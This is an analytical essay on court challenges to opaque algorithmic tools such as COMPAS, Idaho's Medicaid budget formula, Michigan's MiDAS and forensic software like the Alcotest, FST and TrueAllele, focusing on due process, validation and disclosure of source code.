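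All the justices agreed on the result, but two wrote separately. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack worried that her colleagues had used "consider" and "rely" interchangeably. In her view, a judge may consider COMPAS but violates due process by relying on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges to explain on the record the strengths and weaknesses of any tool they considered. She added that the court itself did not understand COMPAS. The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and got few answers. They had then refused, without explanation, to accept a brief from Northpointe, even though, she wrote, the court "needed all the help it could get."

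### Whether a judge can discount the score

A judge does not strictly need to know a score's weights. Doctors use blood tests without knowing the chemistry because someone has counted how often patients with each result turn out to be ill. New York's figures could serve the same purpose for a judge sentencing a New York probationer. Wisconsin had no such figures, and the warnings did not supply any. The *Harvard Law Review* comment *State v. Loomis* (2017) made this its main criticism. A judge who reads that some studies "have raised questions" does not learn which studies or how large a problem they found, and so might discount a score far too little or far too much.

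The weights matter more for avoiding double counting. Horne had already concluded from Loomis's record that he was likely to fail under supervision, and said that COMPAS "reinforced" this. But according to Northpointe's guide, the scores rest largely on criminal history. If nearly all of Loomis's score came from his arrests and parole failures, it repeated what Horne had just read. If much of it came from interview answers about drugs or friends, it contained new information, which Loomis could then have disputed. Without the weights, Horne could not tell how much the score added to what he already knew.

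A number may influence people even when they know it is weak. The *Harvard Law Review* comment on *State v. Loomis* cites research on anchoring, the tendency to start from whatever figure is available and adjust too little. Anchoring also makes Horne's assurance about the sentence hard to assess. He was presumably sincere, but people are not good at knowing what they would have done if they had never seen a number. The comment suggests excluding tools with secret methods, or holding back on their use until more studies exist.

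There is a good case for the court's approach. Bradley pointed out that judges and corrections officers have long made such decisions on intuition, without any tested facts. Banning COMPAS would not stop judges from predicting who will reoffend, and nobody can inspect a judge's intuition either. Loomis's lawyer also conceded that he would not have challenged the same sentence if Horne had never mentioned the scores. "One factor among several" was therefore a more plausible defence here than in Houston, where Magistrate Judge Smith rejected it because district policy tied dismissals to the score.

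The defence gets weaker as the decision relies more on the score. *Code of Silence*, Washington Monthly's 2017 article on secret software in criminal justice, describes a New York prisoner who had spent 26 years in custody, the last ten without a disciplinary infraction, and had a job and a home waiting. The parole board turned him down and cited his "high risk" COMPAS ranking. Neither he nor the board knew how the program had calculated it.

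Secrecy would also be easier to defend if it led to better predictions. Abrahamson cited a 2014 study in which a model using only gender, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests predicted rearrests as well as COMPAS did. A formula like that is short enough for a court to print in the background report.

### Whether a defendant can find an error

Suppose a programmer had accidentally set COMPAS to count every arrest twice. Loomis's report would still have correctly listed 12 arrests, but the bar showing his risk score would have been too long. He could have objected that the bar looked wrong for someone with his record, but he would have had nothing to compare it with. Seeing the inputs and the output helps a defendant catch a clerk's typing error, but it gives him almost no protection against an error in how the score is calculated.

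If a typing error had misstated Loomis's arrests and the true number was 11, he could prove the entry wrong but could not tell whether the error had affected his risk scores. Correcting it might lower a score from 8 to 7, which would move him from high to medium risk on Northpointe's bands, or it might change nothing. The state could find out by rerunning the program with the correct number, without disclosing the code, but the court did not require this.

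The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's case in 2017, and courts elsewhere have since ordered more disclosure. In *State v. Walls* (2017), a Kansas Court of Appeals case, John Walls had pleaded no contest to making a criminal threat and was due for probation. A different risk tool, the LSI-R, rated him high risk. Kansas law allowed the stricter of two kinds of probation only for people the tool rated moderate risk or above, so the score was a legal condition rather than one factor among several. Walls asked for the whole assessment but got only a cover page with numbers under general headings. The judges held that withholding the rest violated due process, vacated the sentence and ordered the state to give his lawyer the questions, the answers and the score for each item.

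Item scores improve on what Loomis had because they show how much each answer counted. But Walls had not asked for proprietary material, and the judges expressly excluded it from their order. The decision is also unpublished, which limits its value as precedent.

Legislatures had often been more interested in getting judges to use these tools. The Wisconsin Supreme Court noted that by 2016 Kentucky required judges to consider risk assessments at sentencing, and Ohio had told its corrections department to select a single tool for the state. The Kansas Legislature has closed risk assessments to the public while leaving them open to the parties in the case. That protects the defendant's privacy but does not require a vendor to reveal its formula.

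Northpointe eventually had to hand over part of COMPAS. In *Flores v. Stanford*, people serving life sentences for crimes they committed as children sued New York's parole board in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York. They said the board used COMPAS without knowing how it treated youth. One of them, L'Mani Delima, was convicted at 13. At 26, he had a high score for violence and had been refused parole three times. In February 2021, the court ordered Northpointe to produce its norm group data and the statistical models behind its general and violent recidivism scales.

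A protective order allowed only eight named lawyers and approved experts to see the material. Northpointe then tried to keep it from the plaintiffs' chosen expert, Cynthia Rudin, a Duke University computer scientist. She and her colleagues had tried and failed to work out what was inside COMPAS, and she had said that the company should be put out of business. Northpointe told the court that giving her access would threaten its existence. The court let her see the material because she had never worked for a competitor and had agreed to keep it confidential.

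So the court judged that Northpointe's trade secrets could stay protected even if one of the company's harshest critics inspected them. The judges in Loomis never discussed a protective order. The New York prisoners had to bring a federal lawsuit in 2018 to get one, and it barred their lawyers from discussing the material with them. In cases about breath tests and DNA software, courts have gone further and ordered vendors to disclose their source code.

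### *Ewert v. Canada*

Outsiders could test whether COMPAS was valid without knowing its secret formula, as ProPublica did using people's scores and later criminal records. Wisconsin could have done its own study the same way, and its Supreme Court treated the lack of one as a reason for a warning. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada found that prison authorities had broken the law because of a similar lack of testing.

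Jeffrey Ewert, who is Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, was serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder. The Correctional Service of Canada had assessed him for psychopathy and the risk of reoffending, using tools that researchers had developed and tested mainly on non-Indigenous people. The results were used in decisions about his security level, escorted leave and parole. He first complained in April 2000. The service acknowledged that it knew of no research validating the tools for Indigenous offenders and said it would get an outside opinion, but never did.

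The law requires the service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that information it uses about an offender is as accurate as possible. The government argued that this duty covered record-keeping, and that a risk score could not be accurate or inaccurate, only better or worse at predicting. Justice Richard Wagner, writing for seven of the nine judges, replied that, if so, the service must take steps to use scores that predict well. The Canadian duty of accuracy therefore includes validity, which Smith treated as a separate question in the Houston case.

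The main issue was who had to prove what. Ewert's expert, the psychologist Stephen Hart, thought the tools were probably culturally biased to some degree but could not say whether the bias was tolerable or profound. A lower court had therefore ruled against Ewert, because he had not shown that the tools were likely to give false results. Wagner held that Ewert did not have to show this, and that it was enough that the service had known of a credible concern since 2000 and had done nothing to check these tools, although research was feasible. To keep using them, the service had to at least study how biased they were.

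Ewert's constitutional claims failed on the same evidence. For those he had to prove that using the tools had no rational connection to the government's purpose, a standard much like the one that defeated the Houston teachers' challenge to validity. He won because of the statute, and Loomis had no comparable statute to invoke. Two judges dissented in part, reading the law as a duty to keep accurate records of test scores. The court declared that the service had breached its duty, but this did not cancel any decision about Ewert, and he would have to challenge those decisions separately.

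Researchers have since done some of the missing testing. Public Safety Canada's *Evaluation of Risk Assessment Tools for Indigenous Individuals* summarises a 2019 study of 653 Indigenous and 1,560 white men convicted of sexual crimes. One tool, Static-99R, predicted Indigenous men's reoffending rates well. Its score for distinguishing men who reoffended from those who did not was 0.66 for Indigenous men and 0.72 for white men, where chance would score 0.5. A related tool, Static-2002R, overestimated Indigenous men's risk and could not reliably make that distinction among them, though this comparison included only 101 Indigenous men.

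The Correctional Service of Canada has also tested the scale it uses to set prisoners' initial security level. Its *CSC Research Progress Overview* (2025) reports that the scale made valid predictions for Indigenous men and women. Outside academics advised on the studies, but the service was assessing its own tool. *Assessing Cultural Bias in Recidivism Risk Tools* (2026) examines two tools used on men in Quebec's provincial correctional system.

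## Benefits cut by formula in Idaho, Arkansas and Michigan

The invented case of Ruth Hale closely resembles a real one in Idaho. About 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities there get help at home through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. They qualify for a place in an institution but choose to live in the community, and the state sets a yearly limit on what it will spend on each of them. In 2011 it changed the formula for those limits, and many people's budgets fell. Some of them sued in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, which is still running.

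### How Idaho set a budget

An assessor hired by a state contractor visited each participant, usually with a guardian or relative present, and filled in a six-page inventory of needs. For using the toilet, for example, the assessor chose between "independent", "supervision", "assistance" and "total support". Software called the budget tool then turned the answers into dollars. It started from a fixed sum, the constant, and added or subtracted an amount for each characteristic. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) gives some of the figures for a plaintiff known as K.C. in 2011–12:

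$24,476.75 (constant) − $3,190.68 (age) + $8,881.87 (living situation) = $30,167.94

Other additions and subtractions then produced her final budget, and she had to plan a year's services within it.

Before July 2011 the constant had been $54,965.65. The state said it was trying to account for people's living situations, which it made a separate item in the formula. The state also changed the weights on other items and dropped some, including whether a person needed help moving about. A lower constant does not necessarily mean a lower budget, because the new item can add money back. K.C.'s living situation restored $8,881.87 of the $30,488.90 cut from the constant. To find out how much the other changes restored or removed, she would have needed both the old and new formulas.

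The complaint alleged that the state had cut assistance by 42%, according to Courthouse News' *What's the Big Secret?* The letters participants received in 2011 gave the new budget and mentioned an inventory of needs and a file review, but did not explain why it had gone down. The state refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret, according to the ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group that represents the participants.

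### Notices without reasons

Twelve people sued on January 18, 2012, and the court ordered the state to restore their services 16 days later. In March the two sides agreed to an injunction that kept the old budgets in place and barred the state from reducing them until it had sent court-approved notices and let the plaintiffs copy specified documents it used in its calculations. The plaintiffs got their services back and a look at the formula long before anyone had decided whether it was sound.

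The notices took much longer. The state's first attempt explained in general terms how it calculated budgets and attached the participant's own calculation and inventory. Judge B. Lynn Winmill rejected it in August 2012 because it did not explain why the budget had changed. The attached calculation covered only the current year, so someone whose condition had not changed could read all of it without learning that the state had rewritten the formula.

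Winmill rejected a second version in March 2014 and extended the injunction to everyone in the programme. The state appealed, arguing that a budget was only a preliminary figure, that nobody lost anything until the state refused a particular service, and that participants had no right to expect the same budget from one year to the next.

In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, Judges Milan Smith and Richard Clifton (2015) rejected these arguments for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Idaho. State rules entitled participants to services up to the value of their budgets, so they had already lost something when their budgets shrank. The state could not use its annual review to reduce that entitlement, because the review was the procedure the participants were challenging. The chance to appeal did not make up for a poor notice, since people need the reasons to prepare their appeal. The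 two judges disagreed only about whether they had the power to review the second notice.

The ruling upheld a temporary injunction and did not address the quality of the budget tool. The injunction restored budgets only from then on and did not compensate anyone for care they had already missed, because the Eleventh Amendment generally prevents federal courts from ordering a state to pay for past losses.

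### What disclosure revealed

Once the plaintiffs' lawyers had the state's documents, they could question the analyst who knew the data. Much of what he said was damaging. The state had begun with 3,512 participant records from 2009 and 2010 and discarded about 1,300 because they were plainly wrong. In another 643, the Medicaid number matched nothing in the state's systems. Others were incomplete or unbelievable, including one that listed a budget of $24 million. The state loaded 998 records into its statistical software, which could use only 733. Nobody found out why at the time, but a later analysis showed that the other 265 lacked crucial assessment data.

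The state therefore built the tool on 21% of its original records. The court's figure of 66% unused seems to leave out the first 1,300. The state replied that 733 records were enough for a statistically significant result. That could be true if the missing records were a random selection, but they were not. The analyst found that the region around Caldwell was substantially underrepresented, which he blamed on a change in how that region kept its database. A larger sample would not have fixed this if the same region's records were still missing.

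State officials estimated that the tool set inadequate budgets for 10% to 15% of participants, which would be roughly 360 to 540 people. The state pointed out that the average participant spent less than the authorised budget. Winmill answered that "averages do not negate specifics", since a typical person can have money left over while hundreds of others have too little.

The state had once let staff reconsider budgets but had since abolished these reviews. Staff had raised 62% of the budgets they reviewed, which suggests that many complaints were justified. That rate can't be applied to all budgets, because people with generous budgets had little reason to ask for a review.

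The state knew it should recalibrate the tool every year but had not done so. It had never checked how many people received too little. A manager testified that the state had always intended to test the tool, but that its lawyers had advised it to stop during the lawsuit that exposed the tool's faults.

### An appeal that few could use

The appeal process mattered because so many errors were expected. A manager could increase a budget only if the participant's "health and safety" required it, but neither the legislature nor the department had defined that phrase. People who lost did not learn why. At a later hearing, the hearing officer could send the case back but could not change the budget. Nearly 39% of participants had no legal guardian or conservator, and 859 of them did not live with a close relative either. When a lawyer asked how the state made sure that appeals got filed for people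 with nobody to help, the manager replied, "I'm not aware that we do anything."

Participants also could not copy the 20-page booklet in which assessors scored them or use it as evidence at a hearing, though they could look at it. Assessors copied the scores from the booklet onto worksheets by hand and added them up, and a difference of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. The booklet's publisher, Houghton Mifflin Harcourt, said that copying would cost it money and that secrecy prevented "teaching to the test", which is much the same reason AI evaluators give for holding back test items.

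Winmill applied the *Mathews* test and found that the risk of error outweighed the publisher's interests. He thought that a protective order, or releasing only the scoring pages and worksheets, would meet most of the publisher's concerns. This would let someone find a mistake in the addition without opening the publisher's whole test to the public.

### The ruling on the tool

In March 2016 Winmill held that the tool itself was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their property and violated due process. The Houston teachers lost a similar argument a year later under the rational basis test, which Winmill did not mention. The outcomes may have differed partly because Idaho's rules entitled each participant to a budget based on an individual measurement of their needs, which an unreliable tool could not provide. No rule entitled Houston's teachers to an accurate measure of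 their teaching.

The two sides' experts disagreed about how to repair the tool, and Winmill did not choose between them. He gave the state 90 days to submit four plans: to improve and regularly test the tool, to define "health and safety", to let participants use the assessment booklet in appeals, and to find each participant a suitable representative before confirming a cut. He also rejected a third draft notice because it let an assessor tick a box saying she had "verified" a change without explaining how.

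The trade secret claim also ended under a partial settlement, which gave participants and the public the right to inspect and copy the state's budget formulas and the data behind them, except for information that would identify people or was otherwise legally privileged. Winmill ordered the state to pay $400,234.26 in legal fees for four years' work, including the investigation of the tool, which few people who receive home care could have paid for themselves.

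### The Supports Intensity Scale

In January 2017, Winmill approved a full settlement that required the state to replace the tool, and the two sides hoped to finish the replacement by 2019. The state chose the Supports Intensity Scale, an assessment published by the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities (AAIDD). According to the ACLU of Idaho, 20 states and Washington, D.C., were using the scale when a court ruled on the dispute over it in 2023.

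The scale uses an interview covering 49 items, such as interacting with people in the community. For each item, the assessor rates the type of support the person needs, how often they need it, and for how long in a typical day, each from 0 to 4. Idaho planned to use the results to assign each person a support level. That level and the way the person chose to receive services would determine a standard package, and the budget would be the package's hours multiplied by the hourly rates. Suppose one level comes with 30 hours of help a week at $20 an hour, and the level below it comes with 24 hours at the same rate. The yearly budgets would be 30 × 20 × 52 = $31,200 and 24 × 20 × 52 = $24,960, so a few ratings near the boundary could change a person's budget by $6,240 a year.

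The state proposed to give people far more information than it gave them in 2011. Each notice would list every item and rating, the scoring key, the standard package and the hourly rates, so a participant could have checked most of the arithmetic. But the state would not provide the user's manual, which tells assessors what to consider when they choose a rating. Without it, a participant could not easily show that an assessor who gave a 2 for an item should have given a 3.

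The participants' lawyers wanted the manual to be available on request only to people whose budgets had fallen and who signed a form acknowledging the copyright. AAIDD refused to let participants have it "under any circumstances", even though it was already selling the manual on its website, which did not explicitly stop anyone from buying a copy.

In the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2023), Magistrate Judge Candy Dale refused to let the state withhold the manual unconditionally. She wrote that without it the assessment would remain a "black box". That seems too strong, because the notice would have included all the items, ratings and the scoring key. Her better argument was that, in cross-examination, a participant who had never seen the instructions could not contradict an assessor who testified that she had followed them.

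Dale encouraged the parties and AAIDD to agree on conditions for disclosing the manual, or else to provide independent assessors who had access to it and could testify for participants. She did not order the state to give the manual to every participant. The state had offered a new assessment by a different assessor, similar to the second laboratory test in *Grimsrud*. Dale doubted that this would solve the problem, although the question was not formally before her. A different assessor could correct the first one's careless mistakes, but would repeat any error that came from the training the contractor gave all of them.

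The state tried to get Winmill to decide the matter again. He refused in the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2024), because the state had earlier told Dale that it wanted a final ruling from her. He added that he agreed with her analysis anyway.

### A right to the manual, and no tool

The participants had won, but they could not make AAIDD work with Idaho. In April 2023, four months before Dale's ruling, AAIDD had given notice that it would not renew its contract with the state. It would negotiate a new one only if access to the manual stayed limited to trained assessors. After the ruling, Idaho had to look for another tool.

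By then the state had also missed a court deadline of June 2022. Winmill found it in contempt in the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025), though he called part of its defence "a close call". He faulted the state for postponing the new tool on its own initiative. Federal officials had told it that, as a condition of extra pandemic funding, it would have to run the old and new assessments side by side for a time. It decided to wait instead of looking for money to run both or asking the court for an extension. Winmill did not blame the state for choosing the scale. A working group that included the participants' own lawyers had reviewed the options, and apparently nobody had thought to ask whether participants could see the manual.

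Winmill ordered the state to pay a year of the lawyers' fees for monitoring the settlement, but he refused to rewrite the interim arrangements. After 13 years on the case, he wrote that "federal courts aren't at their best when supervising complex settlement agreements". He had already appointed a special master, an outside expert who helps the parties carry out the settlement and reports to him. She is Ruby Moore, who directs a disability rights organisation in Georgia, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025).

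The Idaho Council on Developmental Disabilities reported that the search had narrowed to three tools, which the state planned to review with disabled adults and parents. The Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's list of updates includes a final recommendation in February 2026 and information about a pilot in October 2026. The replacement was still at the pilot stage more than 15 years after the change that started the dispute.

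Until the new process is ready, each participant's budget stays at the highest level they have received since July 1, 2011, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*. The order to freeze budgets has therefore protected participants from the 2011 cuts, and it has done more for most of them than the order to repair the tool. But it cannot guarantee that providers will be available. In 2026 Idaho approved a $21.8 million cut to what it pays providers of residential support, and one provider warned that some might close, according to News From The States (2026). Some lawmakers justified the cut partly by saying that earlier pay increases were meant to accompany a new budget tool that never arrived.

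### Why states want a formula

Idaho had reasonable grounds for using a formula. State law requires services to fit within a budget, which has to cover thousands of people with widely different needs. If each assessor chose a figure, two people with the same needs could get very different amounts depending on who visited them. A formula also lets officials estimate next year's spending and see what a change in the rules would cost. When the participants asked Winmill to make calculated budgets optional until a new tool was ready, the state warned that this could raise costs and lead to waiting lists.

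Winmill accepted much of this. In 2016 he wrote that "No state entitlement comes without budgetary limitations", and he refused to hold that every cut would put people at serious risk of having to move into an institution. He objected to a formula that nobody had tested and that participants could not effectively challenge. Consistency is worth much less when the formula is wrong, because everyone with the same characteristics gets the same wrong budget.

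### Arkansas: a rule made without proper notice

Nurses in Arkansas used to assess people with serious physical disabilities and decide how many hours of home care each should get. In January 2016 the state's Department of Human Services began using an algorithm to set the hours. A nurse still asked the questions, but software sorted people into groups based on their answers, and the group determined the hours. The state argued that this was more objective because different nurses might judge the same person differently. Many people's hours fell sharply even though their health had not improved.

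Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, was among those who sued. The litigation revealed calculation errors that no patient could have found from a letter. The software vendor had installed a version of the algorithm that did not properly account for diabetes, and had coded cerebral palsy incorrectly. A nurse might well have noticed that the result made no sense for the person she was assessing, but she no longer had the authority to change it.

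The state lost for a different reason, inadequate public notice. Arkansas law requires an agency to publish the substance of a proposed rule and let the public comment before adopting it. The department's notice about its new home-care programme did not mention that an algorithm would replace the nurses' discretion. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order barring the department from using the algorithm on the plaintiffs, because they were likely to win on this point. A trial judge made the ban permanent in May 2018, a little over two years after the department switched to the algorithm.

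To bring this kind of challenge, the plaintiffs did not have to recalculate anyone's hours or prove that the algorithm measured need poorly. The procedure they enforced also lets people object before the agency has committed itself to a formula. Under a law like this, Hale's neighbour could at least comment that the formula ignores dementia. But an agency can correct its notice, listen to the objections and adopt the same formula again. In 2019 Arkansas moved to a different assessment system, which also used standardised rules to allocate care.

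### Michigan: compensation after the harm

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used an automated system called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud. MiDAS compared claimants' records with their employers' and flagged differences. It then sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, which included a question about whether they had intentionally given false information but did not explain why they were under suspicion. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking because they no longer claimed benefits. If nobody answered in time, MiDAS could find fraud without human review, and the agency could then demand the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount. The state later reviewed about 22,000 of these automated findings and reversed 93% of them.

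Changing the notices would not have helped people whose wages or tax refunds the state had already taken. Grant Bauserman and others sued in 2015 for damages under the due process clause of Michigan's constitution. The state argued that damages were not available for that kind of violation, but the Michigan Supreme Court ruled four to three in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) that the claim could proceed. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement that autumn, and final approval came in 2024, more than eight years after the suit began. Unlike the Idaho injunction, the settlement could compensate people for their losses, but by then some had gone years without the money.

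## Breath tests and DNA software: inspecting the code under court order

In Houston, Magistrate Judge Smith said the school district should stop using a secret algorithm to dismiss people. Police and prosecutors would find it harder to give up breath tests and DNA analysis. Some criminal courts have kept the instrument in use and ordered its owner to show experts the source code, the instructions that programmers write. Judges in New Jersey and New York have done this with a breath-alcohol machine and two programs that analyse DNA.

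### How the Alcotest scored a driver

New Jersey law made it an offence to drive with a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08% or more, however well the person was driving. A first offender just over that limit lost their licence for three months, and one at 0.10% or above lost it for at least seven months. In most of the state, the figure came from the Alcotest, a breath-testing machine made by Draeger. Twenty drivers challenged the machine in the New Jersey Supreme Court in *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008).

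A driver blew into the machine twice. It measured each breath with infrared light and with a fuel cell, which reacts chemically with alcohol, so there were four readings. If the readings were close enough, the machine reported the lowest and truncated it to two decimal places, so that 0.079 became 0.07. Otherwise, the machine prompted the driver for a third breath.

Draeger at first refused to disclose the source code. Michael Patrick King, the retired judge who heard the evidence, therefore relied on black-box testing, which checks whether a machine gives the right answer for samples of known strength without examining how it gets there. After four months of hearings, he found the Alcotest reliable. Justice Helen Hoens, writing for the court, acknowledged that how a machine works may not matter much if it always measures known samples correctly. But once Draeger joined the case, the court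 decided that the constitutional stakes justified a review of the code. The two sides could not agree on a software firm, so each hired its own.

### What the reviewers found and what they missed

The clearest fault affected drivers who gave a third breath. Three breaths produced six readings, but the programmer had set aside space for only four, and the software could overwrite the fuel-cell reading from the second breath. Suppose a driver's first breath was far out of line. The second gave 0.081 by infrared and 0.079 by fuel cell, and the third gave 0.082 and 0.083. The machine should have reported 0.07, which is under the limit, but with the 0.079 overwritten it would have reported 0.08. Black-box tests could easily miss this fault because it appears only when the first two breaths disagree. Draeger's own expert, Bruce Geller, identified it.

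Neither side's reviewers noticed that the software also adjusted some fuel-cell readings upwards. Brian Shaffer, Draeger's programmer, revealed this near the end of his testimony. Fuel cells react more slowly as they age, which makes their readings too low. When the Alcotest detected this, it raised the fuel-cell reading by up to 25% of the gap between it and the infrared reading, so a fuel-cell reading of 0.080 could become 0.081 if the infrared reading was 0.084. The drivers objected that Draeger had advertised two independent measurements. Hoens agreed that the adjustment undercut the marketing, but she accepted it, partly because the machine had measured known samples accurately. The court had ordered the code review to avoid relying on black-box testing alone, but it relied on such testing when assessing an adjustment the reviewers had missed.

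The review also found that the infrared result gave extra weight to the end of a breath. The software averaged the first two measurements, averaged that result with the next measurement, and so on. With measurements of 0.06, 0.07, 0.08 and 0.09, an ordinary average is 0.075, but this method gives 0.065, then 0.0725, and finally 0.08125, which is over the limit. Real differences would be smaller, because the machine accepted a breath only after the measurements had levelled off. To decide whether the weighting was a fault, the judges needed evidence about lungs as well as the code. They approved of the method because air from deep in the lungs best reflects the alcohol in the blood.

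The drivers' expert claimed to have found thousands of programming errors, most of which Hoens dismissed as questions of style or theory. A change to one setting probably affected more people. After a trial judge misdescribed how closely the readings had to agree, the state had Draeger double the permitted range, although the official in charge, Thomas Brettell, knew the judge's arithmetic was wrong. In Hoens's example, a driver's readings of 0.089, 0.080, 0.091 and 0.084 average 0.086. The proper range was 0.081 to 0.091, so the 0.080 fell outside it and the driver should have given a third breath. The wider range ran from 0.076 to 0.096, so the machine would have accepted the readings and reported 0.08, enough for a conviction. This problem emerged in the earlier hearings, before any outside expert had read the code.

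### What the court changed

The court held that the Alcotest was generally reliable. In pending cases, however, the state could not rely on two-breath reports whose readings fell outside the proper range, and it had to recalculate every report with a third breath. The state could do this because the printouts listed each reading correctly even when the final figure was wrong. The court supplied worksheets for the arithmetic, so drivers could benefit from the code review without hiring a programmer.

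For the future, the court ordered the state to have the faults corrected and to turn back on a safeguard Draeger had disabled, which would shut the machine down after a catastrophic error. The state also had to recalibrate the machines every six months instead of every year, print the software version on each report, and give the public specific notice of any later changes. Draeger had to offer defence lawyers and their experts training at a reasonable cost. Hoens declined to impose any particular programming standard.

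### What a likelihood ratio measures

Software that estimates how strongly DNA evidence supports one explanation over another is harder to check than a breath test, which a laboratory can check against a sample of known alcohol concentration. New York City's crime laboratory developed such a program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), for mixtures of two or three people's DNA and used it in about 1,350 cases, starting in 2011.

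One was the federal prosecution of Kevin Johnson for possessing guns. Police had found a pistol and a revolver in two socks wedged behind a refrigerator in his ex-girlfriend's flat, according to ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence*. FST gave a likelihood ratio of 156 for the DNA on one gun and 66 million for the other. The general formula appears in Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues (2019), in *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*. Applied to Johnson, it is:

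likelihood ratio = probability of the DNA results if Johnson contributed ÷ probability of the DNA results if he did not

If the results had a probability of 0.078 with Johnson as a contributor and 0.0005 with only unknown people, the ratio would be 0.078 ÷ 0.0005 = 156. A ratio above 1 favours the prosecution, and one below 1 favours the defence.

The odds that Johnson left DNA on the gun depend on the other evidence as well as the likelihood ratio, so a ratio of 156 does not by itself mean he was 156 times more likely than not to have left it. Suppose that before the test, 1,000 people, including Johnson, were equally likely to have left the DNA. The odds that it was his would start at 1 to 999, and multiplying by 156 would raise them to 156 to 999, a probability of about 14%. From the same starting odds, a ratio of 66 million would make it almost certain that the DNA was his, as long as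 the ratio was correct.

The ratio also depends on how many people the analyst thinks contributed to the mixture. In *The People of the State of New York v. Marcus Thompson* (2019), New York trial judge Mark Dwyer objected that FST gave the defence no way to recalculate a ratio with a different number of contributors. He cited estimates that analysts miscount the contributors to some mixtures of four or more people more than half the time. FST could not handle four contributors, so if an analyst counted three when there were four, the ratio would be unreliable even if the code had no errors.

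### The data that FST dropped

The laboratory had long refused defence requests for FST's source code, calling it proprietary. In July 2016 Judge Valerie Caproni ruled that the code was relevant to whether a jury should hear the DNA evidence (ABA Journal, *Federal judge releases DNA software source code*). Johnson's defence team got access under a protective order. Their expert, the engineer Nathaniel Adams, wrote that the correctness of the software's behaviour "should be seriously questioned". One of the defence's main concerns was an undisclosed function that could remove data from the calculation.

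FST calculated a ratio at each of 15 places on the genome, called loci, and multiplied the results together. At each locus a person has two alleles, or variants, one from each parent. According to *Clarification of the facts around locus dropping in the FST software* (Buckleton and Curran, 2020), FST ignored a locus if the probabilities of the alleles found there added up to more than 0.97 in any of four population groups.

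Finding a suspect's alleles at such a locus proves little, because almost everyone's alleles would be there. The absence of one of the suspect's alleles is much better evidence, and it favours the defence. Suppose the other 14 loci give a combined ratio of 200, and the last locus, where the suspect's rare allele is missing, gives 0.04. The total is 200 × 0.04 = 8, which the laboratory described as "limited" support for the prosecution. If FST ignores the last locus, the total stays at 200, which the laboratory described as "strong" support.

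Matthews and colleagues later ran FST with and without this function on the laboratory's 439 validation samples. The function dropped data in 104 of them (23.7%), though in some of those the change in the ratio may have been too small to matter. It pushed results towards wrongly including people whose DNA was not in the sample. The researchers found no evidence that the laboratory had meant to disadvantage defendants. Adams and two people from New York legal defence organisations were among the study's authors, but they used the laboratory's samples and published code, so others can check the result.

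The laboratory called Adams's criticisms cosmetic and said it stood behind the science. It also said that a state oversight body with a panel of scientific experts had approved the technique, according to the Southeast Missourian's *DNA lab techniques pioneered in New York now under fire*. But that approval came before the laboratory changed the code. Soon after the laboratory began using FST in 2011, its staff found a mathematical problem, took the program offline and rewrote part of it. They ran a "performance check" but did not repeat the full validation study or tell the oversight body. Eugene Lien, an official at the laboratory, said they did not have to because the change had not affected the method, which is hard to accept if the new code ignored data in almost a quarter of the validation samples.

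Caproni's protective order let Johnson's experts read the code but barred them from discussing or sharing it, so their access did little to help people in the other 1,350 or so cases. She lifted the order in October 2017 at ProPublica's request, and the laboratory did not object. The later study of the validation samples depended on the code's release.

Judge Dwyer excluded FST results from several cases, partly because the secrecy had kept independent scientists from assessing the program. In 2019 he acknowledged that the overwhelming majority of New York trial judges who had considered the question disagreed with him. By then the laboratory had replaced FST with a commercial program called STRmix.

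### Why validation studies did not settle *Pickett*

Corey Pickett was charged with murder over a 2017 shooting in Jersey City that killed one person and wounded a ten-year-old girl. Conventional DNA analysis linked him to a ski mask that police found along his escape route. Only TrueAllele, a program owned by Cybergenetics, linked him to a revolver found there. Before a jury could hear the TrueAllele evidence, a judge had to decide whether the relevant scientific community generally accepted the program. He refused to give the defence access to the program's source code, and the New Jersey Appellate Division reversed that decision in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021).

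The prosecution relied on 36 validation studies, only seven of which had appeared in peer-reviewed journals. Mark Perlin, a co-founder of Cybergenetics and the prosecution's expert witness, was an author of six and had advised on the seventh. Judge Douglas Fasciale, writing for the appeals court, cited a 2016 recommendation from the US president's science advisers that independent groups test whether such methods are valid and whether the software carries them out correctly. None of TrueAllele's studies had examined the code. Upturn, a non-profit that supported Pickett, added that the version used in his case was newer than every study the prosecution cited.

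Fasciale also thought that testing could show less about DNA software than about a breathalyser. A laboratory can mix the DNA of known people and check whether TrueAllele includes the right ones, but nobody knows whether the correct ratio for a sample is 1,000 or 100,000. Retesting the sample, as in *Banks*, would not show whether the ratio was correct, because two programs might give different ratios without either having made a mistake.

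This is a good argument for looking at the code, although it understates what testing can do. If a program's ratios are sound, people whose DNA is not in a mixture should score 1,000 or more at most about once in 1,000 comparisons. A laboratory can check this by running thousands of comparisons and counting how many score that high. The check becomes impractical for a ratio like 66 million, because it would take hundreds of millions of comparisons to learn much.

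Eighteen courts had already rejected requests for independent review of TrueAllele's code. Fasciale gave these rulings little weight because many traced back to a 2012 Pennsylvania decision based on two studies co-written by Perlin. He relied heavily on FST as a warning and wrote that the review of its code had shown it to be unreliable. The New York laboratory never accepted that conclusion, and it had stopped using FST months before the code became public.

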